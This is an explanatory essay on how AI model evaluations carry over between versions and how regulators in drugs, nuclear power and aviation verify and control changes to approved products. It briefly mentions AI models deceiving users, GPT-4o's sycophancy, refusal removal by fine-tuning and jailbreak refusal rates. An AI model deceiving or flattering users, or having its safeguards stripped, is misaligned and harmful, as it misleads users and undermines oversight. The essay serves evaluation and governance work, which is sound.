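Evaluators sometimes deliberately test a version other than the one released. OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss model in August 2025, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains why testing only the released version would have been misleading. The released model scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer, but anyone who downloads the weights can train it to stop refusing.

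The OpenAI researchers therefore made a version of gpt-oss without refusals and trained it further to be as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This version did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high risk. That result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

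If the most capable version without safeguards can't carry out a task, the guarded version almost certainly can't either. This inference holds only if removing the safeguards didn't damage the model, the testers got it to perform as well as it could, and the released system doesn't have better tools, more time to reason or later training that makes it more capable. Wallace and colleagues used a near-final checkpoint, which they judged to have similar capabilities to the final one, so even their worst-case estimate depended on applying one version's results to another.

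The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the same approach. In one cybersecurity exercise with seven models, AISI switched off the developers' filters to measure what the models could do. Its tests of GPT-5.5 included a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the model completed in two of ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's warning that such results don't necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get from the model. AISI tested the safeguards separately.

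The released system needs its own tests because a test with safeguards off can't measure how often that system blocks harmful requests, how long an expert needs to find a jailbreak, or how many harmless requests the filters stop. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Measuring either model's hacking ability with refusals removed would have revealed nothing about that difference. Training that removes refusals may also change other behaviour, so tests of the resulting version are weak evidence on whether the released model deceives its users.

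The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 distinguishes between results from different versions of the model. Anthropic tested the final snapshot with safeguards unless it stated otherwise. It also tested a helpful-only version to find out whether the model could run a political influence campaign on its own, and that version remained well below the level needed to do so. The fully trained model refused the task. If the helpful-only version had succeeded, the case for release would have depended much more on those refusals.

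### How many runs a comparison needs

Even a test of the right version leaves uncertainty, because a model can pass many times and then fail. Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts to get a harmful answer and none succeeds. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a perfect record in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

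p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 runs, this gives 0.99 percent. If the model failed more often than that, 300 runs without a failure would be unlikely. The bound is roughly three divided by the number of runs, so showing that a failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. If a model succeeds at none of ten long hacking exercises, the upper bound on its success rate is 26 percent.

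The bound applies only to the kind of request tested, while attackers will look for whichever requests work. Testing 300 rewordings of ten questions gives much less information than testing 300 different questions.

Comparing two versions takes many more runs. Suppose the old version fails 2 percent of the time, and the developer wants to show that the new one is no more than one percentage point worse. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. A standard approximation for the number of runs needed on each version is:

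n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (m − (b − a))²

Here a and b are the true failure rates of the old and new versions, and m is the margin, the largest increase in failure rate the reviewer will accept. With both rates at 0.02 and a margin of 0.01, the comparison needs about 2,425 runs per version, or 4,850 in all.

The 1.645 comes from the one-sided 5 percent test. The test is one-sided because it checks only whether the new version is worse, and 5 percent is the chance of passing a new version that is really a full point worse. The 0.842 corresponds to 80 percent power, which is the chance of passing a new version that is really as good as the old one. One in five equally good versions would therefore fail by chance.

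The result is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| True failure rates, old and new | Margin | Power | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 2% | 1 point | 80% | about 2,425 |
| 2% and 2% | 1 point | 90% | about 3,360 |
| 2% and 2% | 0.5 points | 80% | about 9,700 |
| 2% and 2.5% | 1 point | 80% | about 10,900 |

If a developer instead made 300 runs on each version and saw six failures both times, the scores would be identical, but the new version could still be almost two points worse. Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. In Kaya's study, the estimated change in one of the Llama tests, based on human labels, was only 0.7 points, but the 90 percent interval ran from a 9.1-point drop to a 10.7-point rise. Kaya had decided to treat two versions as equivalent only if the whole interval lay within five points of zero, so this result was inconclusive.

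Giving both versions the same questions can save a lot of work. If their results differed on only 2 percent of the questions, about 1,240 pairs would be enough for the one-point margin. The labels must also be reliable. Kaya's automatic judge rated 21 percent of Qwen2.5-3B's replies as harmful, but 38 percent were harmful according to the human labels. That 17-point difference is much larger than the one-point margin. AISI has released optstop, a tool that concentrates further runs where the results are still uncertain. This saves computing, but the test will still be expensive if a biologist has to read every answer.

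### Same base model, so the same risk

OpenAI used a shared base model to support its older results for o1 and o3-mini. The argument that two versions with the same base model carry the same risk depends on four premises:

1. Both versions come from the same base model.
2. The base model determines the risk in question.
3. Later training was too slight to change that risk.
4. The rest of the released system is the same.

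The developer knows whether the base model is the same, but outsiders usually have to take its word for it.

Whether the base model determines a risk depends on the kind of risk. A model can't easily recite facts about viruses that were missing from its training data, so pretraining limits some dangers. But Wallace and colleagues raised gpt-oss's scores on many biology tests by training it further, although part of that gain came from ending its refusals. Post-training largely creates refusals and sycophancy, so the base model doesn't determine those behaviours.

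Few training steps, similar weights and steady quality scores are weak evidence that later training was too slight to affect safety, because the studies of fine-tuning and rounding found large changes in refusals despite such signs. Repeating the relevant safety test on both versions gives much better evidence. Earlier results are also more likely to hold if they showed a wide safety margin. If the older version failed badly at a dangerous task even with expert help, a few weeks of formatting work probably did not make it competent.

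The premise about the rest of the system can be false even when two versions have identical weights. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 scored much like Mythos 5 when Fable 5's safety filters did not trigger, but like the older Opus 4.8 when they did.

The argument for applying one version's test results to another is much stronger when the two share the same weights than when they share only a base model. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving the user, and inferred that Fable 5's level would be similar because the underlying model was the same. That seems reasonable, since misalignment is a property of the weights and the differences lay in the filters around them. Some requests to Fable 5 went to Opus 4.8 instead, but Anthropic had found a similar level of misalignment in that model, so the rerouting probably made little difference. The same inference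 would not work for resistance to jailbreaks, which depends on the filters.

According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the European Union's code lets developers skip independent outside evaluation if they can show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, and comparable benchmark performance is part of the test. If those benchmarks measured only general ability, some of the copies in Kadadekar's study could have matched their originals on them while refusing far fewer harmful requests. The comparison would also have to include the relevant safety tests, with enough runs to detect a meaningful decline.

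## How regulators check that the product matches what was reviewed

A regulator can apply test results from one version to another only if it knows which version was tested and which one the company sells. A conformity check verifies that the product sold matches what was reviewed. Drug, nuclear and aviation regulators have long used such checks on physical products, with some serious failures.

### The generic drug scandal and reserve samples

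A company that copies an existing drug can show bioequivalence instead of repeating the large clinical trials. This means showing that its version delivers the active ingredient into the blood in about the same amount and at about the same speed as the brand-name drug. In the late 1980s some companies passed by sending the laboratory the brand-name drug disguised as their own, so the study compared the brand-name drug with itself.

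Lachman Consultants' *New Compliance Policy on Retention of BA/BE Samples* (2020) calls fraud by the company Bolar the "quintessential example". Bolar pleaded guilty to federal charges in 1991 and agreed to a $10 million fine. Another company, Vitarine, had admitted using the blood pressure drug Dyazide in place of its own copy.

The FDA responded with an interim rule in November 1990 and a final rule in 1993, now in 21 CFR 320.38 and 320.63. Whoever runs the bioequivalence study must keep reserve samples of both products being compared. If the company hires an outside laboratory, the laboratory keeps them. The company ships enough of each product for both the study and the reserve, and the laboratory randomly picks which containers to use and which to store.

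Some companies argued that the manufacturer should keep the samples, since it made the product and had better storage. FDA refused in *Retention of Bioavailability and Bioequivalence Testing Samples* (1993) because a company that had swapped the product could also swap the sample. If the laboratory holding the samples goes out of business, they must go to an independent third party, not back to the company.

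FDA chemists can detect a swap because a generic and its brand-name original usually contain different binders, fillers and lubricants. If the sample labeled generic contains the brand's inactive ingredients, the study was worthless. This comparison still works after the drug has expired, so the FDA could require samples to be stored for five years after approval. Its investigators normally collect samples during an inspection before approval, but they can return later if doubts arise.

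The FDA estimated that the rule would cost about $100,000 a year for 360 applications, or less than $300 each. Nearly all of that was for buying extra brand-name drugs, and storage was only $2,800. These were averages based on common medicines. According to Lachman Consultants, the requirement was very expensive for some products, such as metered-dose inhalers.

The original rule required keeping enough of each product to run the manufacturer's full batch-release tests five times. Laboratory methods have since improved, and under FDA's *Handling and Retention of BA and BE Testing Samples* (2024), 30 single doses or three multi-dose containers of each product are generally enough, with at least one from every shipment. The generic drug makers' association expects this to lower testing costs, according to RAPS's *AAM seeks clarity, leeway in BA/BE studies guidance*.

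Compliance is still a problem more than thirty years after the scandal. The FDA reports that its inspectors frequently find no reserve samples at the testing site, often because the laboratory has returned them to the company. Sometimes the company's software specifies which numbered containers the laboratory should keep, which defeats random selection. These lapses don't show that anyone cheated, but they remove the evidence that would reveal it. The FDA may then exclude the site's data, and the company may have to repeat the study.

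### Bridging studies between trial and market

Even an honest company often sells a slightly different product from the one it tested. It might run its main trials with a capsule made in small batches and then switch to a tablet that a factory can produce by the million. The company then needs bridging evidence that the trial results also hold for the tablet.

The usual method is another bioequivalence study, this time between the company's own two formulations. Volunteers take both versions at different times, and the laboratory measures the drug in their blood. The FDA normally looks at total exposure and peak concentration. For each, the 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two averages must fall within 80 to 125 percent. The upper limit is 125 percent because 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, so the test gives the same result whichever version is the numerator.

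If a study estimates that the tablet delivers 95 percent as much of the drug as the capsule, with an interval from 88 to 103 percent, the tablet passes. The tablet fails if a smaller study gives the same estimate but an interval from 78 to 116 percent. Kaya judged rounded copies of AI models by the same kind of rule.

The laboratory keeps reserve samples of both formulations under the 1993 rule, so an inspector can check the bridging study as well as the product. Such a study typically needs a few dozen volunteers, whereas a new clinical trial could need thousands of patients.

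The method depends on a well-tested assumption that the same active ingredient at the same concentration in the blood will have the same effect. The method is much less useful for a cream or an inhaler that delivers the drug directly to the part of the body it treats. For some of these products, the FDA asks for a comparison of how patients respond.

### One cable inspection at Vogtle Unit 3

When the NRC issues a combined licence under Part 52 of its regulations, it approves the plant before the company builds it. The licence therefore lists inspections, tests and analyses that the company must perform, each with acceptance criteria. Under 10 CFR 52.103(g), the company may not load fuel until the NRC finds that all the criteria are met.

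Unit 3 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia was the first reactor to go through the whole process. According to the NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document* (2022), its licence originally had 875 of these items, 819 from the standard reactor design and 56 specific to the site. Amendments merged some and removed duplicates, which left 398.

Item 802 concerns electrical cables. The plant's safety equipment has several independent sets of cables so that a fault or fire in one set doesn't disable the others. This only works if the sets are far enough apart. The trays and pipes that carry the cables are called raceways. In one part of the auxiliary building, they have to be at least five feet apart vertically and three feet horizontally, or meet one of six alternatives for less hazardous arrangements. Fully enclosed raceways, for example, need to be only one inch apart.

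| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | The operator, Southern Nuclear, files plans for the cable separation checks |
| November and December 2020 | Its staff write 57 reports about cable separation |
| June and July 2021 | The NRC carries out a special inspection |
| November 2021 | The NRC confirms two violations |
| March 2022 | The NRC completes its follow-up inspection |
| 17 June 2022 | Southern Nuclear reports item 802 complete |
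| 29 July 2022 | Southern Nuclear reports all 398 items complete |
| 3 August 2022 | The NRC finds that all the criteria are met |

Southern Nuclear's *Completion Plan for Uncompleted ITAAC 3.3.00.07d.ii.b*, which covers the same distances in another area of the building, shows that the parties settled the method early. The plan describes the inspections and repeats the criteria in full, but uses "XXX" as a placeholder for the report that would contain the results. The company could hardly change the criteria later to fit its inspectors' measurements without the NRC noticing.

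The standard was clear, but the builders did not always meet it. NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Units 3 and 4* (2021) describes 26 cases in which quality control staff reviewed finished work and missed the faults. Southern Nuclear blamed a culture in which workers didn't follow standards and managers didn't consistently correct them. It repaired the cables and planned new inspections of every room in the affected buildings.

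The company's short notice for item 802, *ITAAC Closure Notification on Completion of ITAAC 3.3.00.07d.ii.c* (Coleman, 2022), quotes the criteria, describes the inspections in each room and declares the criteria met. Southern Nuclear kept the detailed measurements in a separate report for NRC inspectors to examine. The notice reports no relevant findings against the item and doesn't mention the 2021 violations, which the NRC had classified as general construction findings.

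NRC staff read every notice, but mainly to check that it gave a sufficient basis for the company's claim. To verify the work itself, the agency targeted about 37 percent of the items for inspection. Its inspectors made 121 findings over the whole project. Of these, 64 concerned specific acceptance criteria, and all 64 were of very low safety significance. Only the two cable violations ranked higher.

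Sampling can work well against widespread problems. Suppose five of the 398 notices were false and inspectors chose 37 percent of the items at random. The chance that they would pick at least one false notice is 1 − 0.63⁵, or about 90 percent. For a single false notice, it is only 37 percent. The NRC instead ranked the items by how much an inspection would reveal. This should find more serious faults, but the NRC also published the list of targets, so a dishonest company would have known where to be careful.

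If new information materially altered the basis for an item after Southern Nuclear had notified the NRC that it was complete, the company had to report the information and show that the criteria were still met. NRC-approved industry guidance called for an initial warning within seven days, or within 24 hours once the company had declared the whole list complete. Three items needed such a report. For one item on cable separation, the company withdrew its notice and filed another, according to NRC's *Key for Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria (ITAAC) Status Report*.

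The final decision took only five days because the staff had been verifying items throughout construction. The finding covers only the items on the list. Veil (2022) told the commissioners in *Finding in Accordance with 10 CFR 52.103(g)* that the plant's operating limits and other licence conditions are separate, and that the NRC does not verify them as part of the finding.

It is hard to tell how much of the time and effort went into this check and how much went into building the plant properly. The process took more than ten years from the licence in February 2012 and needed inspectors stationed at the site. ENR's *NRC Cites Vogtle Safety Violations as Georgia Power Projects Construction Delays* reported the cable violations together with further delays. But the repairs were necessary because the work was faulty, and finding the faults after the reactor had started would have been much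 worse.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators also compare the product with its approved design. Before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tests a new aircraft, the manufacturer must show that the parts and materials match the drawings. The manufacturer generally may not change the aircraft between that check and the test (14 CFR 21.33). The FAA later certifies each aircraft that comes off the production line.

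None of this prevented the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. The aircraft matched their final design, but an important part of the safety assessment described an earlier design.

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than those on older 737s and mounted further forward, which tends to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. In the early design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it, so repeated activations could move the stabiliser much further than 2.5 degrees.

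In both crashes, a single faulty sensor gave MCAS a wrong reading of the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, and the software repeatedly forced the nose down.

The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in June 2020 that Boeing had presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification of an existing system that would rarely activate, so the FAA paid it little attention. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful but did not submit certification documents detailing the change. FAA flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 and completed its first detailed review of MCAS only after the first crash.

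A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities had reached a similar conclusion in October 2019. It found that the documents Boeing submitted included no evaluation of MCAS as a complete and integrated function. Different FAA groups had seen different parts of the system, so it was hard for any of them to recognise how much it mattered.

An FAA spokesman said in 2019 that the change to MCAS had not triggered another assessment because it did not affect the phase of flight considered most critical, at higher cruising speeds. Aircraft also often need larger control movements at low speed. These reasons might have been acceptable if MCAS had always worked as intended, but they didn't address what the more powerful version would do with a faulty sensor while the pilots were dealing with several alarms at once.

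Boeing held most of the evidence, and some of its own employees were authorised to check compliance on the FAA's behalf. Updating the assessment would have cost little compared with the consequences of not doing so. US authorities grounded the aircraft for 20 months, and in January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the government. A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about design changes that would materially alter the safety information already submitted.

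### What carries over to AI models

| Check | What is compared | Who holds the evidence | When | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve samples | The product in the study and the one the company says it supplied | The laboratory that ran the study | Usually before approval, with storage for five years afterwards | Under $300 per application on average in 1993 |
| Bridging study | The trial formulation and the marketed one | The company has the results, the laboratory the samples | Before approval | A small study |
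| Nuclear acceptance criteria | The finished plant and its licence | The company, with NRC access | During construction, with a final decision before fuel loading | Years of inspections |
| Aircraft conformity | The aircraft and its design documents | Mostly the manufacturer | Before tests and before delivery | Part of certification, but very high if the documents are out of date |

Keeping a reserve sample of an AI model is much easier than keeping one of a drug. A copy of the weights is identical to the original, never expires and isn't used up by testing. Even a very large model fits on an ordinary hard drive. One copy would be enough for every server that runs the same weights, whereas drug batches can differ and the second new reactor at Vogtle needed its own inspections.

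The FDA has the laboratory keep the drug samples because the manufacturer could replace them, and an AI developer that controlled the only copy of a reviewed model could do the same. But an attacker who stole the weights of a leading model could run it without its external safeguards, whereas stealing a few tablets does little harm. A small testing organisation probably couldn't protect the weights. The developer could instead store the copy while the reviewer holds a short digital fingerprint of it, which would reveal a later substitution.

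Most outside testers of AI models can't take a sample. METR, for example, tested Mythos 5.1 through an API, so Anthropic's servers determined which model answered. METR had less control over what it tested than the laboratories that Bolar deceived, which had the physical tablets. Nothing suggests that Anthropic switched the model, but METR couldn't check this independently.

The NRC's timing for physical checks would work poorly for AI models. The NRC could verify cables in June and rely on the result in August because a reactor can't be rebuilt quickly, but a developer can replace a system prompt or a filter minutes after an inspector leaves. The check would therefore have to run at every deployment and continue after launch. Much of it could be automated, and reviewers could also send test requests through ordinary customer accounts at random times. Unlike the NRC, they shouldn't publish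 their targets in advance.

The FAA's ban on changes between the conformity check and the test would suit a short AI review if it allowed urgent repairs to safeguards. Otherwise, a developer that discovered a serious jailbreak on day three of a 30-day review would have to leave it unfixed. With the exception, the developer could fix the jailbreak and record the change, and the reviewers would repeat the affected tests.

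AI reviews could also use a fairly direct equivalent of Vogtle's acceptance criteria. Before the final checkpoint exists, a developer and a regulator would agree on the tests, the number of runs and the highest acceptable failure rate. The developer would then fill in the results for the release candidate. This would make it harder to choose favourable tests afterwards, but it would work better for known risks than for behaviour nobody has thought to measure, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy.

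Bridging studies are harder to copy for AI because it has no equivalent of a drug's concentration in the blood. No single measurement is known to predict how safely a model will behave across many situations. The studies of rounding showed that similar weights and similar quality scores don't predict this. Reviewers can still compare two versions on one property at a time, but they would learn little about deception from matching refusal rates.

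The 737 MAX shows why regulators need to check more than whether the version is the right one. Suppose reviewers assess a model that can only search the web, and the developer later lets it run programs on customers' computers for hours at a time. The weights and their fingerprint are unchanged, so the model would pass a simple conformity check, but its mistakes can now do far more damage. Each safety result should therefore list the conditions it depends on, such as the available tools, the permitted running time and the active safeguards. Software could compare that list with the released system's settings and block the launch, or alert the reviewers, if any condition wasn't met.

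## Which changes to an approved product need a new review

A conformity check can show that a product has changed since its review, but not whether the company needed permission to change it. That depends on change control, the rules for which changes a company may make freely, which it must report and which need a new review. Regulators of nuclear plants, drugs and medical devices all have such rules, because few products stay exactly as they were when approved.

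### Eight criteria for changes to a nuclear plant

The owner of a nuclear plant constantly replaces pumps, rewrites procedures and updates software. Under 10 CFR 50.59, current text in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, it may do so without asking the NRC unless the change affects the technical specifications (operating limits written into the licence) or meets one of eight criteria. The starting point is the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant, its procedures and the accidents it can withstand. The owner needs a licence amendment before making any change that would:

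1. make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent
2. make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse
5. create the possibility of a type of accident that the report doesn't cover
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from those in the report
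7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
8. depart from the methods of calculation behind the safety analysis

Without the restriction on methods, the owner could make a worse design look acceptable by using a more lenient calculation. The owner may still adjust a method if the results are conservative or essentially the same, or switch to a method that the NRC has approved for that purpose. Under an equivalent rule, an AI developer would need permission to replace its jailbreak test with an easier one, even if the model didn't change.

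The owner applies the criteria itself. Its staff first screen each proposed change to see whether it could adversely affect how the plant's equipment performs its function. If it could, they evaluate the change in writing against the eight criteria. The owner keeps the records and sends the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC’s Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59* (2016) cites NRC staff estimates that each reactor had about 475 screenings a year, which led to about five evaluations. The staff also estimated that the criteria alone led to only about one amendment request per site every ten years, or about one for every 4,750 screenings at a site with one reactor.

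### The NRC's 2026 proposal

In July 2026 the NRC proposed two amendments to the rule. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let owners use numerical risk estimates to show that a change raises the likelihood of an accident or malfunction by no more than a minimal amount. The estimates would come from a probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates how often combinations of failures would damage the reactor core or release a lot of radioactive material early in an accident. Owners could use these estimates only if the NRC had accepted their risk model in an earlier application and the change preserved safety margins and backup protections.

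The other amendment would let an owner change some calculation methods without approval if the NRC had already approved the owner's programme for checking such methods. The agency would then spend less time on individual methods and more on how companies check them.

Neither amendment seems to be in force yet. Comments closed on 31 August (*A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, Nuclear News, 2026), and the NRC's chairman expected the Commission to consider a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027 (*NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, Power Magazine). On 28 October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalised under Executive Order 14300. Some advanced reactors already have an alternative to the eight criteria, because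 the NRC accepts an industry method for plants whose licences rely more heavily on risk assessment (Federal Register, 2026).

AI developers could not easily copy the numerical approach. Nuclear engineers have decades of data on how often valves and pumps fail, but a new model has no such history, and attackers change their methods when a safeguard works.

### Three tiers for drug changes

The FDA sorts changes to an approved drug by how likely they are to harm its quality in ways that affect safety or effectiveness. Under 21 CFR 314.70, a change with "substantial potential" for such harm needs approval before the company sells the changed product. The company notifies the FDA of a moderate change before or when it distributes the changed product, and it describes minor changes in its annual report.

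| Potential for harm | What the company must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | Get approval before distribution | A new formulation |
| Moderate | Notify the FDA at least 30 days before distribution | Some changes to the container |
| Moderate, but on a list of changes that need not wait | Notify the FDA, then distribute as soon as it receives the notice | A stronger warning on the label |
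| Minimal | Describe the change in the annual report | Removing a colouring |

As with a clinical trial, the company may go ahead after 30 days unless the FDA objects. Here, the FDA objects by telling the company that the change needs approval or that information is missing. If the FDA rejects a change that the company has already made, it can order the company to stop distributing the affected drug.

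The rules also depend on whether a change adds or removes a safeguard. A company can add a warning at once, but it generally needs approval to remove one. This makes sense because a delay in adding a warning could hurt patients, while a delay in removing one mostly costs the company sales. A similar rule for AI models would let a developer tighten a filter at once and report the change, but require approval before the developer loosens it.

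### Plans that the FDA approves in advance

Some medical devices contain AI models that the maker wants to retrain regularly, such as a model that looks for tumours in scans. Requiring a new submission for every update would be slow and would probably discourage improvements. In December 2022 Congress therefore gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker may then make the changes in the plan without another submission.

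The FDA's guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024 and updated in August 2025, recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the intended changes, an explanation of how the maker will collect data and retrain, test and release each update, and an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks. The plan for the tumour program might allow retraining on images from a new type of scanner if the new version still finds at least 92 percent of tumours in a fixed set of test scans. If it finds only 90 percent, the maker can't release it under the plan.

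A plan can cover only changes that keep the device's intended use, and the FDA recommends that it include a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. A plan to "improve performance" would be too vague. The maker also has to follow the plan, so it can't lower the 92 percent threshold after seeing the results.

This works well for an AI developer that knows what it will adjust after launch, such as a filter's false alarm rate. It works less well for general-purpose models, because a plan's tests could miss an unexpected change such as GPT-4o's sycophancy.

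### How the European Union treats modified AI

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have it assessed again after a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change after release that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial.

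These provisions apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and not to general-purpose models themselves. Most of the Act's duties on high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them, to December 2027 for systems like applicant-ranking software.

General-purpose models have separate rules, and the European Commission explained who must follow them in its July 2025 guidelines. A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification leads to a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

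If a model was originally trained for 90 days on a cluster of chips and a customer trains it for another seven days on the same cluster, the customer has used about 8 percent of the original computing power, so would not normally become the provider. Computing power is easy to measure, but the SafeTune tests of brief fine-tuning showed that it is a poor guide to safety.

The one-third figure doesn't apply to the original developer. Under the guidelines, anything the developer does to a model after the start of its large pretraining run, whether before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer's existing duties therefore continue through further training, which doesn't create a new model with new duties.

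The EU's voluntary code of practice sets out what those duties involve for the most capable models. By the time a developer releases a model, it must give the EU's AI Office a model report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The AI Office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if it gets an interim report. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification has been "materially undermined". The code's examples include further post-training, additional tools or more computing at the time of use that materially change the model's abilities or behaviour. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish the updated risk assessment and report before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

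The code comes closer than the other AI rules to the nuclear criteria, because it covers the effect of a change on the safety argument. But under the code, the developer does its own assessment and doesn't have to wait for approval. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026, so a developer that wrongly treats a change as immaterial risks a fine.

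### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report.

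The statute doesn't define "substantially modified". These large developers must explain in a published safety framework how they determine when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Each company therefore writes and applies its own test. One developer could count any further training as substantial, while another might count only a rise in its own risk rating.

The public can still check a large developer's conduct against its framework, because the law requires the developer to follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The approach is reasonable while nobody knows which changes matter most, but it works only if the company's criteria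 are precise, because an official can't verify that a developer correctly applied a vague promise to report "significant" changes.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to bring it closer to California's law. Its rules on reports for new and substantially modified models largely follow California's, so companies will probably use the same criteria in both states. Ziosi's report also mentions a similar framework in Illinois.

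Both state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer, so a model just below the threshold at launch could cross it through further training.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a general-purpose model has passed a review that covered its weights, system prompt, filters and tools. The developer now wants to make one of four changes. The rules for nuclear plants, drugs and devices apply to such a model only by analogy.

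**A new system prompt.** Much depends on what the developer edits. Asking for shorter answers would normally pass a nuclear screening, and a drug company would put a similarly minor change in its annual report. Under the drug rules, the developer could immediately add instructions on how to respond to a suicidal user, but would need approval to remove them. The EU code doesn't list system prompts among its examples, but the developer would still have to update its report if a new prompt materially changed the model's behaviour. In California, it isn't clear that a model with a new prompt but unchanged weights counts as a modified model.

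**A weaker misuse filter.** A developer might loosen a filter for a good reason, such as blocking fewer harmless questions from biologists. But if the share of harmful requests that the filter blocks falls from 99 to 97 percent, three times as many get through, which is hard to describe as a minimal change. The nuclear and drug rules would both probably require prior approval, and the EU code would require an updated report if the original safety argument relied on the filter. The California statute doesn't specify whether a filter outside the weights is part of the model, but a large developer would break the law if it failed to provide a level of protection promised in its framework.

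A developer might give an approved model another week of reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards successful answers. Under the nuclear criteria, the developer would have to show that no relevant risk had risen more than minimally, which would take new tests with enough runs to detect a decline. A device maker could go ahead if its plan covered the training and the new version passed the agreed tests. The EU code explicitly names further post-training. In California, whether the change needs a new review depends on the developer's own definition.

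**A new tool that lets the model run code** would allow it to run harmful programs that it could previously only write. Of the four changes, this one best fits the nuclear criterion on new types of accident. An advance plan for a medical device probably couldn't cover the change if the tool gave the product a new use. The EU code lists additional tools among its examples. SB 53 has no equivalent wording, although a developer could include new tools in its own criteria.

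| Rule | New system prompt | Weaker filter | Week of further training | Tool that runs code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear criteria, by analogy | Approval if it removes an important protection | Probably approval | Approval unless tests show at most a minimal increase in risk | Approval |
| Drug tiers, by analogy | From annual report to approval, depending on the edit | Approval | Probably approval | Approval, perhaps a new application |
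| Device plan, by analogy | Allowed if planned | Allowed if planned and tests pass | Allowed if planned and tests pass | Probably outside the plan |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems only | New assessment if unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose | Same test | Same test | Same test |
| EU code of practice | Not listed; update if material | Not listed; update if material | Listed; update if material | Listed; update if material |
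| California's SB 53 | Silent; developer's criteria | Silent; developer's criteria | Silent; developer's criteria | Silent; developer's criteria |

The rules are most consistent on the tool and the weaker filter. Both would need approval under the older systems, and in Europe, either would require an updated report if the change were large enough. The state laws don't settle any of the four cases.

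### San Onofre and the risk of self-classification

Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators of the two reactors at its San Onofre nuclear plant in 2010 and 2011. In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils separate water around them. The company concluded under 10 CFR 50.59 that it needed license amendments only for some related technical specifications, not for the new generators themselves.

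On 31 January 2012, a tube in one of the new generators leaked. Inspections found that more than 100 tubes in that reactor had worn against each other after less than a year of use. *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015) gives an estimated radiation dose to a member of the public of 0.00005 millirem. The legal limit is 100 millirem a year. But neither reactor ever restarted, and the company closed the plant for good in 2013.

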